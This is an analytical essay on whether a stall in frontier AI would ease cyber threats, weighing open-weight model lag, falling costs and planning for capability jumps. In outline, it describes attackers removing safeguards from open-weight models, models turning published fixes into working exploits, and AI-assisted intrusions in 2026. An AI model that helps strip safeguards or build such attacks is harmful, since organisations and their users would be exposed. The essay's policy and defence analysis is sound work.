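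A success rate of 9 percent would have made little difference if each attempt had taken a mathematician a year. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, so if failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a developer can try every well-known problem as soon as its model has a small chance of solving one. More than 3,600 problems on OpenAI's list remained open after the release, and a later model that solved one in ten of those would add another 360 results at once.

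## How much of the security threat would remain if the frontier stalled

If the best AI models stopped improving today, most people who attack computer networks would still be using weaker ones. Open-weight models would continue to catch up with the frontier, and the price of a given capability would probably keep falling. Attackers could also build better tools around existing models, use more computing power for each attack, or start using models that are already available. The best data on all of these changes comes from cybersecurity.

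### Open-weight models catching up

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor customers, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one therefore determines how long a dangerous capability stays under some control.

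AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It measures lag by release dates, so an open-weight model that performs like a closed one released five months earlier is five months behind. AISI tested models on 70 tasks, each for a specific skill, and on a simulated company network that it estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and got similar results.

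| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests of specific cyber skills | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| US government tests of cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US government tests of overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
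| New, better defended UK networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Later estimates are in the same range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on Epoch AI's cyber capability index in October. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index.

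In July AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. The result in the last row of the table removes much of that doubt. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model, the first open-weight model to reach this level, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks.

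If the same lag held after a stall, open-weight models would match today's best released models between April and July 2027. Those include GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into that hardest network in every run. The wait could be shorter, because a stalled frontier is easier to catch than a moving one. It could also be longer, because a worldwide shortage of chips or money would slow open-weight developers too, and the few companies that publish strong models could stop doing so.

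Later still, such models might run on a home computer, where no company could monitor their use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. It is less certain that this still holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

### Whether weaker models catch up completely

A lag measured in months does not show how much the remaining difference matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the answer depends on whether the measure of performance has a ceiling. They compare a frontier developer that spends more every year with a developer whose budget never grows. Better chips and methods help both, so their effective compute after t years is:

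frontier developer: C₀·bᵗ

fixed-budget developer: C₀·aᵗ

- C₀ is the effective compute with which both start.
- b and a are yearly growth factors, with b greater than a and both greater than 1.

If a measure P never falls as compute rises and has a maximum, both developers approach that maximum, and the difference P(C₀·bᵗ) − P(C₀·aᵗ) shrinks to zero. If P has no maximum, the difference normally lasts or grows. The exceptions are measures that rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

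The same test results can produce both a capped measure, such as the success rate on one-hour tasks, and an uncapped one, such as time horizon. Fogelson and colleagues assume that each year chips improve 1.36-fold, methods improve 2.8-fold and the frontier developer triples its spending. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year for the frontier developer and 3.8-fold for a developer with a fixed budget. The table uses their published constants and METR's older doubling time of seven months, and starts both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023.

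| | March 2023 | March 2027 | March 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, frontier | 6 minutes | 11 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 6 minutes | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | 12 percent | 89 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 12 percent | 56 percent | 92 percent |

In Fogelson and colleagues' curves, the gap in time horizon grows from about 10 hours in 2027 to about 1,300 hours in 2031, while the gap in success rate on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than 8. They call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

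In the same example, the frontier developer has 81 times the effective compute of the fixed-budget developer by March 2027, because it has tripled its spending four times. If it then stopped improving, the fixed-budget developer would catch up on both measures in about 3.3 years if chips and shared methods kept improving, or in about 14 years if only chips did. A stall caused by researchers running out of ideas would therefore keep strong capabilities scarce for much longer than one caused by investors leaving.

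Open-weight developers are much closer to the frontier than this example suggests, because they raise their own budgets and learn from frontier models. The example better describes small groups that train models with their own money.

The effect of a stall on security depends on which harms stop growing once models reach a certain level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities do most of their damage once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Similarly, once a cheap model can break into a neglected network, a better one adds little. But the number of targets an attacker can handle has no obvious limit, and success against an alert defender depends on which side is better at the time. A stall would therefore expose weak, fixed targets to more and more people,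 while a well-defended organisation would still be most at risk from attackers with the strongest models.

### The falling price of a given capability

Genewein and colleagues cite a 5-fold to 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. AISI's tests suggest that cyber capability is also getting cheaper, though unevenly. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, at $6.12 against $15.17.

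V4-Pro, the very cheap model, was also much weaker at long attacks. On the simulated network it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The prices are also advertised prices, and a developer may be selling below cost to win customers.

In a controlled test reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already published fixes for the flaws, but users had not yet received the updates. The table uses this as the starting price of a serious attack and shows what such an attack would cost if prices kept falling.

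| Yearly fall in price | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (only chips improve) | $1,000 | $670 | $440 |
| 5-fold | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| 13-fold | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |

The first row describes a stall in which methods also stop improving. In the other two, developers keep finding ways to run the same capability with less computing power, which they would have good commercial reasons to do if they could no longer sell better models.

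The price of AI models matters most to criminals who fail often. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If the chance is 1 percent, a $100 attempt is worth making only if success would gain the attacker more than $10,000. For a $10 attempt, the threshold falls to $1,000. Cheaper models therefore endanger small firms and clinics that few skilled criminals would have bothered to attack. A state intelligence service that picks a handful of valuable targets gains much less from lower prices.

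### Better tools and more computing

Attackers can get more from an unchanged model by improving its harness, the software around it. The yearly gain is hard to estimate because developers usually update tools and models together. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said that this kind of software has led to a real increase in what attackers can do, and such software was spreading quickly in autumn 2026.

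More inference compute can make an existing model better at cyber tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises tests in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent time horizon of 3.1 hours on such tasks. When the testers repeated the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Cyber time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so that gain is roughly equal to ten months of progress. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Returns also diminish, so another tenfold increase would probably add less.

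Computing would stay plentiful in most kinds of stall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If quarterly additions stayed at their present level, total capacity would still double in about 15 months, assuming that past additions grew at the same rate and that few chips were retired. Companies that had planned to use the new chips for training might then rent them out more cheaply.

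### Capability that attackers have not yet used

Many attackers have been slow to use AI, and one argument that they will stay slow is that attacks need stealth and reliability, while a language model may fail unpredictably. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replies that phishing kits, ready-made packages for tricking people out of their passwords, were also unreliable at first and still made money. Attackers also do not need to automate everything, since help with one slow stage can change what an attack costs. The paper adds that models near the frontier already strain existing defences without a further breakthrough.

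In early November 2026, attackers still appeared to be doing less than they could. Software companies were finding and fixing flaws at a surging rate, but experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Nobody can say how much capability was going unused, but attackers could draw on it without any new model.

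### The attacks of autumn 2026

The NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* gives advice on defending against them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors, and that one of the tools used was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using that tool.

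According to the NCSC, attackers were combining software written for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made them faster, more thorough and more persistent than people without these tools. But the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

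Japan's figures support the same conclusion. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least eight times the earlier daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many breaches would have happened without it. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

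The NCSC's account is the best available evidence of how much threat would remain after a stall. The attackers it describes were mostly exploiting old weaknesses, and many used models that were months behind the frontier. If the frontier had stalled in the summer of 2026, most of these attacks could still have happened. Better open-weight models probably contributed to the rise in attacks, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, just before the rise began. Open-weight models would keep improving in this way for some months after a stall.

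The defences that good practice provides already exist and do not depend on stopping AI progress. But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the flaws now at risk of exploitation as "tolerated for far too long", and some organisations that have left a weakness open for ten years will not close it in the next six months.

### What a stall would give defenders

Defenders can use the same models. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from AISI, describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. The largest effort so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core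 of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month that autumn.

This head start lasted about five months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that malicious actors had access to models with similar abilities, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was freely available and had weak safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but the British and American government tests also show open-weight models advancing quickly in cyber capability.

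While frontier AI keeps improving, each new model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders have to start again. In a stall, the set of flaws that AI can find in a given program would stop growing. If defenders repaired half of the remaining flaws every quarter, about 6 percent would be left after a year and 0.4 percent after two. Developers could also check new code with the best available model before releasing it, which would leave little for an attacker with the same model to find.

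That advantage depends on repairs reaching the machines that need them. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws, according to The Record. The Firefox test shows why delays are dangerous. Devices that never receive updates will stay exposed however many flaws developers fix.

Defenders are also less free to let AI act alone. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC writes that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records can do as much harm as an intruder. David Chismon, another of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature.

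People in the industry disagree about how far open-weight models even out the balance between attackers and defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue has a point about large technology companies, which have the staff to deploy a new defence quickly, but the critic's argument fits most other organisations better.

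A stall would also end an advantage that defenders now have. Early access to closed models lets them work several months ahead of anyone who depends on open-weight models. Once open-weight models caught up with the stalled frontier, both sides would have the same tools, and defenders would have no newer models to restore their lead.

Attackers would therefore probably gain more than defenders in the first year or so after a stall. Open-weight models could reach today's frontier within about seven months, prices could fall several-fold, and criminals could adopt tools that already exist. All of this could happen faster than most organisations replace old systems. From the second or third year, defenders of well-maintained software should gain more, as repairs accumulate and attackers run out of new abilities. This timing is a judgement, because Fogelson and colleagues' framework covers whether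 a capability will spread but not which side will benefit. The outlook could be worse for biological threats, because once a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, no software update can make people immune to it.

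## Whether security plans may rely on a plateau

A defender who expects AI progress to stall has a reason to put off expensive protection. If it does stall, attackers might gain for another year or so, but repairs would then start to catch up. Waiting saves money only if the stall arrives and lasts. If progress continues, the defender will face stronger attackers while relying on systems that were adequate only against weaker ones.

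### The argument from bursts of progress

In their February 2026 paper on cyber attacks, Zhuo and colleagues give a short argument against taking that risk:

1. A plateau is possible. Economic constraints, regulation or diminishing returns could slow investment, and the most severe predicted cyber risks might then never materialise.
2. Present models already strain existing defences, particularly when attackers add tools and other software to them.
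3. AI progress has come in lulls and bursts.
4. A sudden jump in capability can overtake a security plan that depends on slow progress.

They conclude that defenders should prepare for stronger adversaries before those adversaries fully appear.

They cite Floridi to support the possibility of a plateau, but Floridi forecast only a financial crash. This does little to weaken their argument, which doesn't depend on how likely a plateau is, so even someone who expects one can accept every premise.

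Present defences are under strain, which is a reason to protect systems against today's attackers even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Because progress has come in bursts, there is also reason to prepare for stronger attackers. Evidence of both the strain and the bursts has grown since February, with the AI-assisted attacks in the autumn and GPT-6 Astra's sudden success against AISI's hardest simulated network.

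Even so, uncertainty about a plateau is not quite enough to show that companies should prepare for fast progress. A meteorite could also strike a company's building, but companies do not reinforce their roofs against meteorites. The argument must also show that preparing costs little compared with the loss it would prevent. If a plateau comes, a plan that assumes fast progress will have wasted money, so whether to prepare depends on how that waste compares with the loss from being unprepared.

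### How lulls weaken the will to prepare

*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) explains why a lull could be dangerous. Policymakers may relax when there are few striking new results, and companies may press them to remove safety rules so that growth can resume. People who warned of rapidly rising risks also lose credibility, so officials may distrust even their new proposals.

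During a lull, chips get cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train in the field, so a new method could scale up much faster than the last one did. Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had first appeared when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a gain of that size would take about 11 years. A three-year lull would bring a gain of only 3.4-fold, so this effect would be large only after a long lull.

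Leicht adds that the first chatbots' faults did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them. After a lull, a new generation of AI would enter organisations that already rely on AI, leaving less time to find the new systems' weaknesses. If those systems used a different technical approach, existing safety methods might not work on them.

The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 was a partial test of Leicht's claim about complacency. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that talk of a slowdown would make preparing for powerful AI seem less urgent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the leading models were clustering around similar results and that this might be the "best case scenario for AI". *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* said Washington was quickly deciding that AGI was no longer a worry, partly because some people there found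 that conclusion convenient. Within six months, the best time horizon had grown more than fivefold.

There was no lull in 2025, so the appearance of one was apparently enough to change the conversation. Both accounts describe what people in Washington were saying, but neither shows that an agency cut a budget or cancelled a programme, which would be stronger evidence that lulls reduce preparation.

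A jump in AI capabilities brings government attention back. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* reports that the White House began weighing executive actions after Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities it judged too dangerous to release publicly. If attention falls during lulls and returns after jumps, governments will tend to start preparing after the danger has arrived, which is too late for any measure that takes a long time to put in place.

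Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually revive interest. The two AI winters did end, but each lasted about six years, so a lull could outlast an organisation's three-year plan. Leicht's argument is stronger for governments, which have to maintain expertise and institutions for decades, than for a company setting this year's security budget.

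### The case for planning on the worst

National security officials often see a danger coming without planning for its worst form. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three examples. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce the country's global commitments. Revolutions across the Arab world pushed Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes and had to improvise.

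Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause even greater disruption. They want leaders, whether bullish or bearish about the technology, to be ready to adapt their plans. They point out that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

The examples are all crises that happened. A fair test would also include crises that officials feared but that never came, and the cost of preparing for the worst form of each. Without those cases, the examples show that being caught unprepared does serious harm, but not that planning for the worst is worth the cost.

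Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND made a similar case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He said that AGI was plausible and its consequences profound enough for national security officials to plan for it. He asked what the government would do if a lab announced that its next model could match a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A few analysts could draft an answer in some months, so even a small chance of needing it justifies the work. Replacing old computers in every hospital costs far more and needs a closer comparison of costs and benefits.

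### When preparing pays

A simple rule makes the comparison:

prepare if p × r × L > C

- p is the chance of a capability jump during the life of the plan.
- r is the share of the loss that preparation would avert.
- L is the loss from a jump that finds the defender unprepared.
- C is the cost of preparing.

Suppose preparing costs 1, a jump without preparation causes a loss of 20, and preparation averts half of that loss. Preparation then saves 10 if a jump comes, so it is worthwhile once the chance of a jump exceeds 10 percent. Someone who is 85 percent sure of a plateau, and thinks a jump is the only alternative, puts the chance of a jump at 15 percent. Preparing saves them 1.5 on average and costs 1, so they should prepare even though they expect the money to be wasted.

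If preparation averts only 5 percent of the loss, it saves 1 when a jump comes, so it only breaks even if a jump is certain. How well the preparation works therefore matters as much as the forecast. Halving r raises the required probability as much as doubling C does. People who argue about AI progress, however, mostly argue about p.

The example leaves out several things that could change the decision. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the other numbers the same.

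| Version of the example | Chance of a jump above which preparing pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10 percent |
| Preparation also prevents present losses of 0.6 | 4 percent |
| Preparation itself makes a jump 6 percentage points more likely | 16 percent |
| The same money would prevent present losses of 1.8 elsewhere | 18 percent |
| Preparing costs another 1 in lost credibility if no jump comes | 18 percent |
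| The defender could wait, and half of all jumps would give enough warning | 18 percent |
| The defender bears only a quarter of the loss | 40 percent |
| Preparation averts only 5 percent of the loss | 100 percent |

Someone who is 85 percent sure of a plateau should prepare only in the first two cases, so the original example proves less than it seems to.

Waiting is the most tempting alternative to preparing now, and whether it is better depends on how often jumps give enough warning. If a jump is 15 percent likely and comes without warning, the expected loss is 3 from waiting and 2.5 from preparing now. If half of all jumps gave enough warning to prepare in full, the expected loss from waiting would be only about 2.3. In this example, preparing now is better unless at least 37 percent of jumps give enough warning. Few jumps did in 2026. AISI, for example, had expected its hardest network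 to resist for much longer than it did. False warnings, which the calculation ignores, would also increase the expected loss from waiting.

A hospital that neglects its security passes part of the loss on to patients, insurers and any organisation whose network connects to its own. If it bears a quarter of the loss and counts only that share, it will reject measures that are worthwhile for society. That is a reason for governments to fund or require some preparation. For the same reason, two people who agree on every probability can recommend different spending if one advises the hospital and the other the health ministry.

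A more basic omission is that measures can make some outcomes worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict strong models to governments and trusted parties, but fear of concentrated power is a reason to make them widely available. Either kind of measure could increase the losses it does not target, and a planner who counts only the losses it prevents would miss that increase.

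### Money for present threats

An organisation that prepares for stronger AI may neglect dangers it already faces. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that Washington should not pursue AGI at the expense of adopting today's AI. They want the US government to train its staff, modernise its computers and data systems, and fund university research. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing while current systems have profound effects on the people they serve.

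This objection is strongest for organisations that lack basic security. The NCSC found that good practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn. A clinic that has not updated its software for years should do so before it pays for an exercise about superhuman hackers.

But the basics also help against stronger attackers, so much of the spending serves both purposes. If a defender fixes an old weakness today, next year's models can't exploit it. Horowitz and Kahn accept some overlap of this kind. They want officials to keep thinking about AGI, and they observe that some of the best policies for the present would also bring more advanced systems closer. Their forecast has held up less well than their point about budgets. In September 2025 they wrote that leading models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022, including shallow reasoning, but models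 have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

The objection still applies to measures that are useful only after a jump. Such a measure has to be worth more than the best present use of the money, as in the row of the table where the alternative prevents losses of 1.8. It may still be the better choice if the jump would be very damaging, but its supporters have to compare the two.

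### False alarms

People who warn of a jump that does not come may be ignored the next time. Even accurate warnings carry this risk. If the chance of a jump is 15 percent a year, the chance of three years without one is 0.85³, or 61 percent, so an adviser who gives the correct probability will probably look alarmist over that period.

Leicht recommends hedging predictions, stating openly that a plateau is possible, and asking for capacity instead of narrow rules that suit one forecast. A regulator with technical staff and access to models can study whatever happens, including a lull in progress. *Radical Optionality* similarly favours government capacity that would be useful in many scenarios, because there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what such AI could do.

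Seeking more publicity is a riskier response. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026), Leicht warns that deliberately drawing political attention to AI is "a volatility-raising play". Attention may bring money and laws quickly, but advocates cannot control which laws pass, and opponents organise too.

Officials can also protect their credibility by justifying a measure mainly on its present benefits. If preparation prevents 0.6 of present losses, the chance of a jump needed to justify it falls from 18 to 13 percent, even when a false alarm costs 1. The adviser who puts the chance at 15 percent can then recommend it. A quiet year would also do less damage to an agency if it had promised fewer successful break-ins rather than protection from an attack by superintelligence.

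### Arms races

When one state builds up its forces for protection, a rival may see a threat and respond, leaving both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of an AI race with China creates this dilemma, because each country takes the other's investment as evidence that the race is real. A 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs* had already argued that the perception of a race would lead countries to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems.

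The pressure to move fast affects safety directly. Arbel and Tokson quote US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who assumes a rival is about to make a decisive breakthrough can easily reach that conclusion. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that speed gives a lasting lead, since AI methods leak. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. A government that accelerates frontier AI to protect itself may therefore bring forward the capabilities it fears in others.

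This objection is strong against preparing by building more powerful AI, but weak against most defence. For example, a power company doesn't threaten anyone by being able to restore its grid after an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes.

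Some of these measures could still alarm a rival, which might see a new counter to its forces as preparation for an attack. Mitre warned the Senate subcommittee that states' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, and that misjudgements could set off arms buildups. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. That would help if rivals could check one another's promises, but Anthropic's unreleased models show how hard such checks are even between companies in one country.

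### Worst cases without a limit

The expected-cost rule sets no upper limit on the loss. If L is 20 million instead of 20 and preparation still averts half of it, a measure that costs 1 is worth taking whenever the probability is above one in ten million. Nobody can show that a danger is less likely than that, so an official could use the rule to justify almost anything.

An article in Lawfare criticises the rapid timelines of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and warns that leaders who think the contest for superintelligence is existential could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. It gives examples from the Cold War, when fear of communist infiltration ruined people's lives and careers in the United States. The domino theory, which held that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours, also helped draw the country into Latin American coups and the Vietnam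 War.

Someone who applies the rule to an enormous loss should be just as strict about r. For the most extreme dangers, there may be no evidence that a proposed measure would work, and the measure could itself cause a disaster. If a crash programme to win an AI race raised the chance of nuclear war, enormous losses would appear on both sides of the calculation, and the result would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. The rule gives no useful answer in such cases, and a planner needs some other limit.

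In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning a company from releasing a model has all three, while a grant to repair a hospital's network has none. They also want supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict open-weight models or the movement of researchers between countries.

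This limit allows a great deal of preparation, and drastic action when the evidence is good. But it could make the response to an emergency too slow. If a jump in AI progress gave attackers a new capability within weeks, a legislature might need months to agree on what to do. Lawmakers could reduce that delay by approving narrow emergency powers, and the conditions for using them, in advance.

### AI as a normal technology

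Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the expected-cost calculation itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a grounded probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters give personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably quantify a policy's consequences either, or even be sure whether it would increase or reduce the danger.

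They separate two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war, because that risk depends on choices people have yet to make. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to have been zero all along, as the asteroid's was, and they put catastrophic misalignment in that category.

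A jump in cyber capability is harder to dismiss as speculative, because AISI recorded one in its own tests in 2026. That record is far too short to support a precise probability, but a planner only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below the threshold. If reasonable estimates range from 2 to 40 percent and the threshold is 10 percent, the estimates don't settle the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection succeeds. If a measure prevents present losses at least equal to its cost, the threshold is zero and the dispute about probabilities doesn't matter.

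Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation for different reasons. They want policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their central strategy is resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They call three groups of measures "no regret": strengthening democratic institutions, building technical expertise and trust, and direct help such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A fourth group, which includes open model releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change their approach.

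Their view of AI as a normal technology therefore does not depend on a plateau. They accept that attackers, unlike companies, do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a technology. They also concede that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

They are optimistic because defenders have absorbed powerful tools before. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have long worked at a scale no person could match. Developers made many of them freely available, and they became standard defensive tools. This precedent is encouraging for finding flaws, but GPT-6 Astra planned and carried out a whole break-in in AISI's tests, which those programs did not do. Earlier transitions were also painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites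 and search engines.

The main remaining dispute is about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies to confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because its techniques are widely known and open-weight models follow within months. They expect such policies to fail suddenly if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models. Yet the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tests could be valuable if defenders used it to repair software. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think evaluating models before release could give defenders more time if done well. Both sides should therefore want defenders to have the money and staff to use that time.

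Critics who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology can still accept much of their advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects at first do not show that the technology is normal, because an abrupt change could still follow. But it allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, and argues that the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic that governments will act. Resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few companies by order. Restrictions are therefore easier to adopt, even where they work less well.

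### Why the fastest case is not the alternative

A security plan relies on a plateau if it fails badly when progress continues. Most good plans avoid this without assuming that superintelligence will arrive next year, and they still make sense if progress is slower.

To show the difference, suppose the earlier example also includes a more ambitious plan that averts 90 percent of the loss but costs 6. The table gives the average total of spending and losses under each plan.

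| Plan | Cost of preparing | Loss if a jump comes | Average total if a jump is 15 percent likely | Average total if a jump is 70 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on a plateau | 0 | 20 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Prepare moderately | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Assume the fastest case | 6 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

Moderate preparation costs the least on average when the chance of a jump is between 10 and about 63 percent. People who disagree widely about AI can still choose the same plan if their estimates fall in that range. If the chance is 15 percent, planning for the fastest case would cost more than twice as much on average as relying on the plateau.

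*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) offers a method for making such choices when nobody agrees on the numbers. Jake Sullivan, who was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or plateau for a long period, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The two possible answers to each question give eight worlds, four with a plateau.

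Sullivan and Feldman propose their most extreme measures for a world in which superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. The United States might then consider a new Manhattan Project, with public mobilisation and wartime secrecy. If AI progress plateaued, they would pay less attention to loss of control but would still manage the risk of biological, cyber and military misuse. If superintelligence were achievable and easy to copy while China raced, they would prioritise resilience over containment.

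They advise officials to take the world they think most likely as their base case, but to make their strategy withstand the most dangerous worlds too. For each policy, officials should ask whether it works in several worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if the base case were wrong. Someone who expects a plateau may therefore make it the base case, but still needs a plan for the other four worlds.

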